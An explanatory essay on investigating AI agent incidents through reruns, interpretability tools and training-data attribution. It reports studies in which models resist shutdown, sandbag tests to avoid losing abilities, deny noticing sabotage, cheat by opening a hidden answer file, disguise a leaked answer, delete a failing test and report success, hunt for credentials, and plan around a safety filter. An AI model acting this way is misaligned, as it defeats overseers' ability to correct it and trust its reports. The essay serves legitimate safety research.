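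The objection holds for the clearer instructions, which remove an ambiguity but also add pressure to comply. Either could explain the change. The version that moves the shutdown to the end is better evidence because it removes the conflict without telling the model to obey. It makes a strong aversion to shutdown unlikely in this setting. It does not rule out that the model resists shutdown in order to finish its task, and researchers at Palisade agree with Nanda that something like a drive to finish the task explains much of the resistance.

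It is less clear how far the results apply elsewhere. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own version of the test, these also worked less well than their own instructions. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), reports that across more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, the strength, clarity and position of the instruction all affected whether models obeyed it. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt. Even if a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3 percent, which could matter if millions of people use it.

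### Edits that change more than one thing

In 2026, a team advised by Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated four more kinds of suspicious behaviour. The team calls this work "model incrimination", although it is also meant to clear models. The team read transcripts for possible motives, edited the prompt or environment to tell them apart, and then checked the answers with other methods.

In one scenario, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to improve an email to investors. It learned that its employer's main client was using the employer's product to surveil an ethnic minority, and it added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs. Removing the human rights content lowered this to 35 percent. Other single edits had much smaller effects, and the rate came close to zero only when the team removed several factors together.

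The company's location shows why it helps to test changes to several factors together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65 to 59 percent. But once the team had removed the other main reasons to warn investors, the same move lowered it from 19 to 3 percent. Those stronger reasons had masked the location's effect, so an investigator who tested only one factor at a time would have missed it.

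DeepSeek's R1 model had a different motive for misleading its evaluators. It found a note from "another instance" of itself that had secretly made a test too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9 percent of runs, compared with 7.4 percent when the note came from a whistleblowing developer. Other models didn't show nearly as large a drop. In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it should be consistent with its earlier self.

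The team also resampled R1's reasoning until it contained no sentences about who had written the note. The rate of deception fell only to 33 percent. Changing the note's author had a much larger effect than removing those sentences, so the sentences probably don't account for all of the author's influence.

Some of the edits changed more than the team intended. Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, had to find a secret number by asking a program that gave unreliable hints, and it often cheated by opening the file where the number was stored. When the team presented the test as a casual guessing game, cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 percent. But the model's reasoning showed that it now sometimes treated the task as a hacking puzzle, which gave it a new reason to open the file. The edit lowered the stakes but also changed the apparent rules, so the 20-point drop may understate the effect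 of the stakes.

### The dispute over o3

The fourth investigation concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. R1 and o3 took an arithmetic test after reading a document that said any model scoring above 50 percent would lose its knowledge of arithmetic instead of being deployed. Both sometimes got questions wrong on purpose. R1's reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail, so the apparent motive, self-preservation, may not be the real one.

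When the team told R1 that the goal was an accurate picture of its abilities, it still sandbagged in 34.9 percent of runs, sometimes after acknowledging the clarification and reasoning its way around it. The team then tried two more careful edits. One made the passage about consequences look less like an instruction and removed a line about wanting to deploy the model. The other moved the passage into a record of past changes, which explained that the policy still applied but that the developers hadn't meant the model to see it. Either edit largely eliminated sandbagging in both R1 and o3, and the team wrote that confusion explained almost all of the sandbagging.

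A researcher who worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed in the comments. That study found that o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences. The researcher argued that if o3 were merely confused, it should have been confused in those cases too.

One of the team's members replied that a threat to deployment would be uniquely confusing because it clashed with another sentence in the prompt, which said that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. Removing that sentence and varying the consequences again would settle this, and the researcher already had data from such tests, with samples of 200. Without the sentence, o3 still sandbagged under many versions of the prompt when its deployment or abilities were at stake, and the unrelated consequences still had no significant effect.

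The team member accepted that this answered the objection and regretted the wording of the original conclusion. They still thought the two edits were evidence of confusion, because the team had designed them for R1 and tried them on o3 only once, rather than searching for edits that worked. The researcher was unconvinced and argued that some combination of edits can almost always make bad behaviour disappear.

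The benign explanation seems sound for R1, and nobody in the exchange produced evidence against it. For o3, confusion probably contributed in the team's version of the test, but it doesn't explain all the results from the earlier study. The researcher claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging came from wanting to avoid the consequences, and how much is still unknown. The two groups also used differently worded documents, and the team couldn't read o3's full chain of thought.

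The dispute shows how an investigator could stop testing too early. Two well-designed edits gave the same reassuring answer, and it took someone with a large collection of other results to show that the answer was incomplete. A company that wants to clear its model has a strong incentive to stop after those two edits.

### What a rerun needs

Rerunning the agent first requires access to the model that did the damage. If the provider has updated or withdrawn it, reruns measure the tendencies of a different model. Some tests also need more control than a customer normally has. The shop could change a tool result and run the agent again, but resampling from the middle of a thought requires the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue it. The model incrimination team worked mainly with open models because open models allow a wider range of experiments.

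The investigator also has to rebuild the agent's surroundings without repeating the harm. The shop would need a copy of the customer database as it was before the deletion, and a stand-in for the warranty system that can return an empty list or a timeout. An agent that broke into another company is much harder to rerun, because nobody can send it back to the real target. A replica may lack the detail that triggered the behaviour, or look so artificial that the model behaves as it would in a game.

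It makes sense to start with unedited reruns, which show how often the agent repeats the behaviour. If it never does, the replica may be wrong or the behaviour may be rare. An act that occurs once in 1,000 runs will probably not occur in the first 100. Without a baseline rate, investigators cannot tell whether an edit makes the behaviour less common.

Investigators can study a rare act with far fewer runs if they restart the agent from a later point in a transcript where the act occurred. Kimi K2.5 cheated on the secret-number test in only 6 of 99 runs. When the team took the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six and let the model continue, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. Investigators can learn from this what followed from the paragraph, but not why the model wrote it.

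Cost limits how many reruns an investigator can do. Chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one that long with 100 continuations each would take about 14,400 runs. Macar and colleagues name computing cost as the main limitation of their method, and most of their continuations were only text, whereas an agent's can involve dozens of tool calls in a simulated office. If each of the shop's reruns cost $2, the 1,540 needed to test the deadline would come to about $3,100. The shop would do better to test the empty list first, with 20 or so runs of each version, because an effect large enough to explain the loss of the 412 records should show up in a small number of runs.

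## Looking inside the model

The shop's model never mentioned the warranty dates it had read at step 7. Reruns can show how often it disregards dates like these, but not whether it had registered them when it deleted the records at step 20. Its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, might show this. A large model has dozens of layers, and each produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. If those numbers contained information about unexpired warranties at step 20, it would be hard to argue that the model had simply missed the dates.

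Activations have a clear advantage over reruns as evidence about a single incident. An investigator with the weights and the complete original input can feed the saved text back through the model without generating new tokens. This reproduces the activations of the original run, apart from small rounding differences. But nobody can interpret activations directly, and every tool for interpreting them introduces errors.

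### Scores for each part of the input

Before large language models, most explanation tools used feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map that highlights the pixels that contributed most. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory. In principle, it adds the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each part by the average change it makes to the output.

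In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers. This erases everything the classifier has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should change completely. Some popular methods still produced almost the same saliency maps, which looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. A saliency map can therefore look convincing while containing almost no information about the model.

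SHAP can give a document the same score whether or not correcting it would have prevented the deletion. For the out-of-date memo and the empty warranty list, a deletion can be scored as 1 and no deletion as 0. If either document alone is enough to make the agent delete the records, whichever one SHAP adds first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 0.5. If the agent deletes the records only when it sees both, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each again averages 0.5. Correcting the list would save the records only in the second case.

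Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For moderately rich classes of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves when an input changes. Running the model many times on altered inputs can work better, so an investigator who can rerun the model gains little from SHAP.

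### Probes

A probe reads the activations themselves. To build one for the shop's case, the developer could run the model on several hundred clean-up jobs. In half of them the warranty list would be empty because nobody had a warranty, and in the other half it would contradict records the model had just read. The developer would save the activations, h, at the moment the list arrived and fit a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that this score is high for the contradictory lists and low for the others:

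score = w · h + b

The probe would output one number for step 12 of the real transcript. The developer would test the probe on examples held back from training, ideally of a different kind, such as hotel bookings.

A probe can pass that test and still mislead, because it might be computing the contradiction itself from other information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe learns those too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. The model may also carry information it never uses, so even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the contradiction influenced the deletion.

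In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set their probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses. The probe then caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the concepts researchers choose to test for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to discover a model's concepts without researchers specifying them in advance. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains as a model having more features than dimensions, so the features overlap. Under this hypothesis, no single number in the activations represents a concept such as "warranty".

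A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, ĥ, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

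Anthropic used these features to analyse Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected customers in April 2026. In one training episode, the model had to delete some files but lacked a deletion tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. As it considered doing this, a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The name, which is easy to overinterpret, is Anthropic's summary of the texts that activate the feature.

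The strongest reason for scepticism came from Google DeepMind. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the team gave this research lower priority.

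Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding hypotheses. An investigator who already suspects that the agent misread a list should build a probe, but one who has no idea why the agent acted might learn something from the autoencoder features that were active. That seems right, although the features won't include a concept the autoencoder never learned, and an investigator could easily mistake the concept's absence for evidence that the agent didn't use it.

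### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one token. In Anthropic's 2025 *Circuit Tracing* method, researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in built from more readable features. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and, eventually, to the chosen token. Then they remove the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram.

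For example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They use interventions like this to validate a graph, because it describes the stand-in and its predictions might not hold for the real model. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cautions that reconstructing a model's activations may not reproduce its behaviour.

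Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come mostly from that quarter.

One later graph concerned a model that disregarded a tool's output, nearly the reverse of the shop's problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

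The graph contained features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both this early result and the tool's, but more strongly on the early one. A reader of the transcript could see that the model had ignored the tool. The graph also shows that the model had an answer before it called the tool, which is the sort of detail an investigator would want about step 12.

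### Steering

Researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by changing it and watching what the model does. They choose a direction, v, such as the one for a feature or the average difference between activations in two kinds of text, and add it to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αv

The strength, α, can be negative, which suppresses the concept. A random direction of the same size serves as a control, because any large enough push will disturb a model.

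Anthropic used steering to study destructive actions by an early version of Mythos Preview, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. It resampled real transcripts from just before the destructive act. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic hadn't expected this and suggests that positive emotion pushes the model to act immediately.

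In another transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. That activity alone does not establish that the feature drove the search, because suppressing the feature and amplifying it both reduced the searching. The model did its task by ordinary means when the feature was suppressed, but declared the task unsafe and refused when it was amplified. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour before stronger amplification stopped it.

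An active feature with an alarming name could help produce the behavior under investigation, help suppress it, or both. An investigator can't tell which from the activations alone. Steering can help, but it requires sampling new continuations, so like any rerun it can show only what the model tends to do.

### Putting activations into words

A newer group of tools, which includes activation oracles, gives results in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation as input and answers questions about it. Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers, such as what language a text is in. The answers depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rephrased questions slightly, scores rose or fell by up to 10 percent. One oracle, given an activation from a request about bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation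 about memorable brand names.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the activation reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. The two train together to make the reconstruction, AR(z), as close as possible to the original:

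loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the verbalizer's text for h

The idea is that if one can rebuild an activation from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how accurately the activation is rebuilt on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

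This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. When an explanation sounds like a train of thought, that is partly because another model wrote the training examples.

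Editing an explanation can still change a model's behaviour in the way the edit suggests. In a test with a rhyming couplet, the explanation of one activation indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", although steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

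### How much of the text is invented

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured invented content in explanations from the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text the open model had been reading. Another judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about that text, such as its topic or tense.

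| Model under study | Questions answered correctly from the explanation | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how explanations can be so useful and yet so inaccurate. The source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text stated a man's real name, but it gave the name variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

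In the last column, a claim counts as unsupported if the source doesn't contain it, even if it correctly describes what the model expects to come next. The rates therefore don't mean that three-quarters of what these tools produce is false. The claims an investigator cares about are those about the model's own processing, and nobody has a comparable error rate for them because there is no text to check them against.

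Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) adapts both checks to sparse autoencoder features. These checks help with a theme such as "the user is a Russian speaker", but an investigation often depends on a specific detail.

The shop's investigator, for example, has to choose between "the model accepted the empty list" and "the model noticed that the list was wrong". Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well one released autoencoder separates accounts that differ in a single claim, using its own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor ranked true accounts above accounts of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true account above a fluent account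 with one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 73 percent, so the tool may have had no ability to tell these accounts apart. The study is a draft and covers only one autoencoder. The false claims were also about the conversation, and these should be easier to check than claims about what the model was thinking.

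Better training can reduce the number of claims a verbalizer invents. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer's output became vague and full of hedges. The judge could check only claims about the input text, so a verbalizer might become accurate about that text and stay unreliable about everything else.

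### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

The most extensive published use of these tools on agent transcripts is in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's testing. Its best-known figure is that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested.

Anthropic got most of this evidence by applying an activation verbalizer to the token that opens each of the model's turns and having a grader check the explanations for signs of suspicion. It left out scenarios that openly mentioned testing. The explanations showed no suspicion for 83.0 percent of the remaining turns, were ambiguous for 9.4 percent and showed some suspicion for 7.6 percent. In that last group, the model's own text usually didn't mention the suspicion.

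The 29 percent seems to come from a different count. One test could split into several conversations, or branches, each of which the model saw separately. Of these branches, 71.3 percent contained no unspoken suspicion, which leaves 28.7 percent that did. Most full test transcripts contained some unspoken suspicion, partly because certain tests ended with a "debrief" that discussed testing more openly. The same evidence can therefore give a figure below 8 percent or above 50 percent, depending on the unit counted.

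As a control, Anthropic ran the procedure on about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions and found unspoken suspicion in seven of them, or 0.3 percent. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer falsely reports suspicion indiscriminately. But coding sessions rarely resemble dramatic scenarios, such as an agent facing shutdown, and Anthropic acknowledges that the false alarm rate could be higher when the stakes are high. It also built a probe for unspoken suspicion, but the probe was noisy and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's.

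Steering gives better evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to being tested in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, especially cooperation with users' harmful requests. Steering with random directions had smaller or insignificant effects.

Anthropic also examined individual episodes in a way much closer to a forensic investigation. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It then submitted the answer with an artificially wide margin of error, reasoning that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

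No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This timing could matter a great deal in a real case because it separates a mistake from the cover-up that followed. The model's own reasoning is strong evidence of the cover-up. The evidence for an accident is weaker because it depends on features being absent.

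In another episode, Mythos Preview was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success. The verbalizer's text referred to a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The sparse autoencoder produced no feature for grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is reasonable, but if the autoencoder can miss a concept that appears on a tenth of the tokens, the lack of a relevant feature for the database search is weak evidence. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts of a grader influenced what the model did.

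The tools can also support different conclusions about intent. After a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned to work around the filter by having the user add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer described the model as regarding its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected a plan to get around a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

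The same doubt applies to Anthropic's more general finding that Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 often recognised their transgressions while committing them. A feature for rule violation might activate because the model judges that it is breaking a rule, or because it is writing a command that people usually write when breaking one. In the credential search, Anthropic found signs that the model represented its actions as risky, but no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the company's white-box work on recent models as "limited".

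### Whether activations contain the cause

Even an accurate description of what a model represents may leave out why it acted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this by asking predictors whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some predictors had only the transcript, while others also had one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested, even after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

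The tools' output usually mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the output of natural language autoencoders explicitly said that one caused the other in 0.6 percent of cases. The predictor had to guess from a concept appearing near the behaviour, and it could generally make that guess from the transcript without the tools. Similar tools have been more helpful in finding behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, so this result doesn't show that they are useless for other purposes.

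Bazzani and Mossing ran into the same difficulty with a version of the hint experiment. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to work this out from the autoencoder's text alone. The changes that improved their autoencoder on most other tests didn't help on this one, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps.

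Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. This is plausible because the shop's model didn't need to compute whether it would still delete the records if the list were different. If they are right, even an investigator who could read activations perfectly couldn't learn from them whether the empty list was necessary for the deletion, and only reruns could address that question.

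Activations may be more useful for questions about what the model knew. Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it made up a result without saying so. Text decoded from activations in the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. An investigator could use such phrases to distinguish a fabrication from an honest misreading. However, scores on this test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare autoencoders.

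### A million tokens and one set of weights

Each attribution graph explains one token, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand a graph even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Natural language autoencoders write about 500 tokens for every token they explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An agent run can reach a million tokens, and explaining all of them would give investigators 500 million tokens of commentary to read, much of it invented.

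Sampling tokens takes less work than reading them all but can miss the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario, looking for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They found this suspicion less often than a grader who read what the model had written, because the model had voiced it in only a small part of a long response. If the relevant passage makes up 1 percent of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

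Researchers have started to work on whole transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of up to 256 neighbouring tokens, with one explanation per window. At the largest size, a million tokens would need about 3,900 explanations. Averaging helped reveal fabrications, which stretched over many tokens, until the window grew wider than the fabricated passage. It made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn. Averaging might also hide a brief moment of doubt before a deletion.

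Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces sparse autoencoders that work with averages over a whole turn, and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened transcripts sampled during training by recording the peak activation of each feature on a list of worrying ones. It flagged transcripts in the top 1 percent compared with a reference set. Another model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most concerning of those that remained. This is a practical way to find leads, but longer runs are more likely to have high peaks. If each turn had an independent 1 percent chance of crossing a threshold for innocent reasons, a run of 200 turns would have an 87 percent chance of crossing it at least once. The reference set therefore needs to contain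 runs of similar length.

These methods require the weights of the model that caused the incident and a tool fitted to that model. Anthropic analysed several early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that the findings may not fully represent the final one. It also found that the effect of an individual feature often changed during training, so steering results from one version are weak evidence about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders seem to transfer well between versions of the same model, though they didn't study this carefully. Training a new autoencoder takes a lot of compute. The main stage for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

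The furniture shop can't do any of this itself, but it could ask the developer to keep the exact weights and examine the activations at steps 7, 12 and 20. It could also ask the developer to examine activations from similar jobs in which the list was empty because nobody had a warranty. Without that comparison, the developer couldn't rule out that text about "missing warranty data" at step 12 is just what the verbalizer produces whenever a list comes back empty.

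## Tracing behaviour back to training

Suppose reruns showed that the shop's model often accepts an empty list that it should treat as suspect. It would have learned this behaviour in training, and other businesses that use the model would want its developer to find out how.

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. Preference training gives it pairs of answers and pushes it towards the better one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that score well, usually comes last. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Testing each checkpoint for the behaviour takes little compute and can help narrow the search for where it began.

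### Finding the stage

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, through the training of OLMo 3, a model whose training data and checkpoints are public. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a line such as "That's wrong!" The model abandoned its correct answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent of the time after preference training. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

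For OLMo 3, that points clearly to preference training. But when Blank and colleagues tested the official checkpoints of another open model, Tülu 3, sycophancy fell slightly at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied three other sycophancy tests to open models and found that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already established much of the behaviour, and that preference training often added little. An investigator therefore can't assume that a behaviour arose at the same training stage in different models.

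If nobody knows what changed between two checkpoints, an investigator can compare their weights or activations. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives billions of numbers that are hard to read, so it is often more useful to feed both checkpoints the same text and subtract their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves activation differences that reveal the subject.

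This could help if somebody had fine-tuned the shop's model on a few thousand database clean-ups, but it may help less if the habit came from broad training on many subjects. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) cites the same finding as a reason to distrust tests on models narrowly fine-tuned to misbehave, because the traces can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to detect.

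### The effect of a single example

Once the developer knows the training stage, it can look for the examples that influenced the behaviour. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard, but retraining a large model once for every example is too expensive.

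Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. If the model has n training examples and someone removes one of them, z, the formula is:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z), the loss on z, measures how badly the model does on that example. Its gradient, ∇L(z), gives the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z had been pushing the weights the opposite way. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole dataset curves around the current weights, and so how much that loss rises when the weights move.

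The smallest possible case has one weight, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 9. If the loss on each number is ½(θ − z)², the best value of θ is the mean, 4. The curvature H is 1, and the gradient for the number 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The formula predicts what happens if 9 is removed:

change ≈ (1/3) × 1 × (−5) ≈ −1.67

The formula gives an estimate that θ will fall to about 2.33. The true new value is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5, so the estimate captures only two-thirds of the real change.

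The error arises because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change to a dataset that otherwise stays the same. The number 9 was a third of the data, and the remaining numbers constrain θ less. For a mean of n numbers, the formula captures (n − 1)/n of the change, so the error from removing one number in a million would be negligible. But if an investigator removed a third of the million, the formula would miss the same fraction of the change as when removing one number of three. This is worrying for large models, whose behaviour probably depends on many examples rather than one.

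The mean is also an unusually easy case, because there is only one best value and fitting always finds it. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction at that point. They found that the formula's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Both assumptions usually fail for large language models, so the estimates for those models have errors that more data won't remove.

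To link an example to a behaviour, the investigator also needs the gradient of the loss on the behaviour itself:

change in loss on the behaviour ≈ (1/n) ∇L(behaviour)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that removing z would make the behaviour less likely. In the shop's case, the behaviour could be the text of the deletion command at step 20. But the highest scores might then go to examples that taught the model how to write database commands, which wouldn't explain why it issued this one. The investigator could reduce this problem by also scoring each example's influence on a harmless alternative, such as a message asking the manager to check the list, and subtracting that score from the first.

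### From handwritten digits to language models

A model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence in models up to that size.

Grosse and colleagues didn't check their estimates against retraining. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* explains that earlier work had concluded influence functions in neural networks don't approximate retraining well. They come much closer to a different quantity, which is roughly how the finished model would change if someone adjusted the weight of one example while keeping the model close to its current state. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with that quantity. They also studied only pretrained models, and say that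 their results concern how a model became able to give a response, not why the final assistant gave that response rather than another, which is what an investigator usually wants to know.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation needed to trace behaviour back to training data by compressing each gradient into far fewer numbers and combining results from several models trained on random parts of the data. The method was tested on image classifiers and fairly small language models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that, with too much compression, a training example that influenced the behaviour may score no higher than an unrelated one.

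In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether such methods find the right kind of example. They chose a property of English, such as the use of "himself" in "The boy hurt himself", and trained one small model on text that included it and another on text that didn't. They picked test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, then tested whether three influence methods would trace those sentences back to the text left out of the second model's training.

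On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property, and results varied by method, model and property. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 highest scores in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Some of these apparent misses may be correct, because a model doesn't necessarily learn a fact from the document that states it, but checking this would require retraining.

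### Matching the words

Sometimes an investigator only wants to know whether a model's words appeared in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks this for the OLMo models. The tool finds passages in an answer that match the training data word for word, then ranks the source documents by keyword.

OLMoTrace finds training text that matches a model's output, but doesn't estimate how much that text influenced the output. If it found "no customer is under warranty" in an old insurance document, that would show that the model was trained on the phrase, not that it would have written something different without it. Finding no match is also weak evidence that a text had no influence, since models can learn from text without copying it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables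 was enough to stop OLMoTrace from matching longer code snippets, because each new name interrupts the match.

### Removing the suspects and training again

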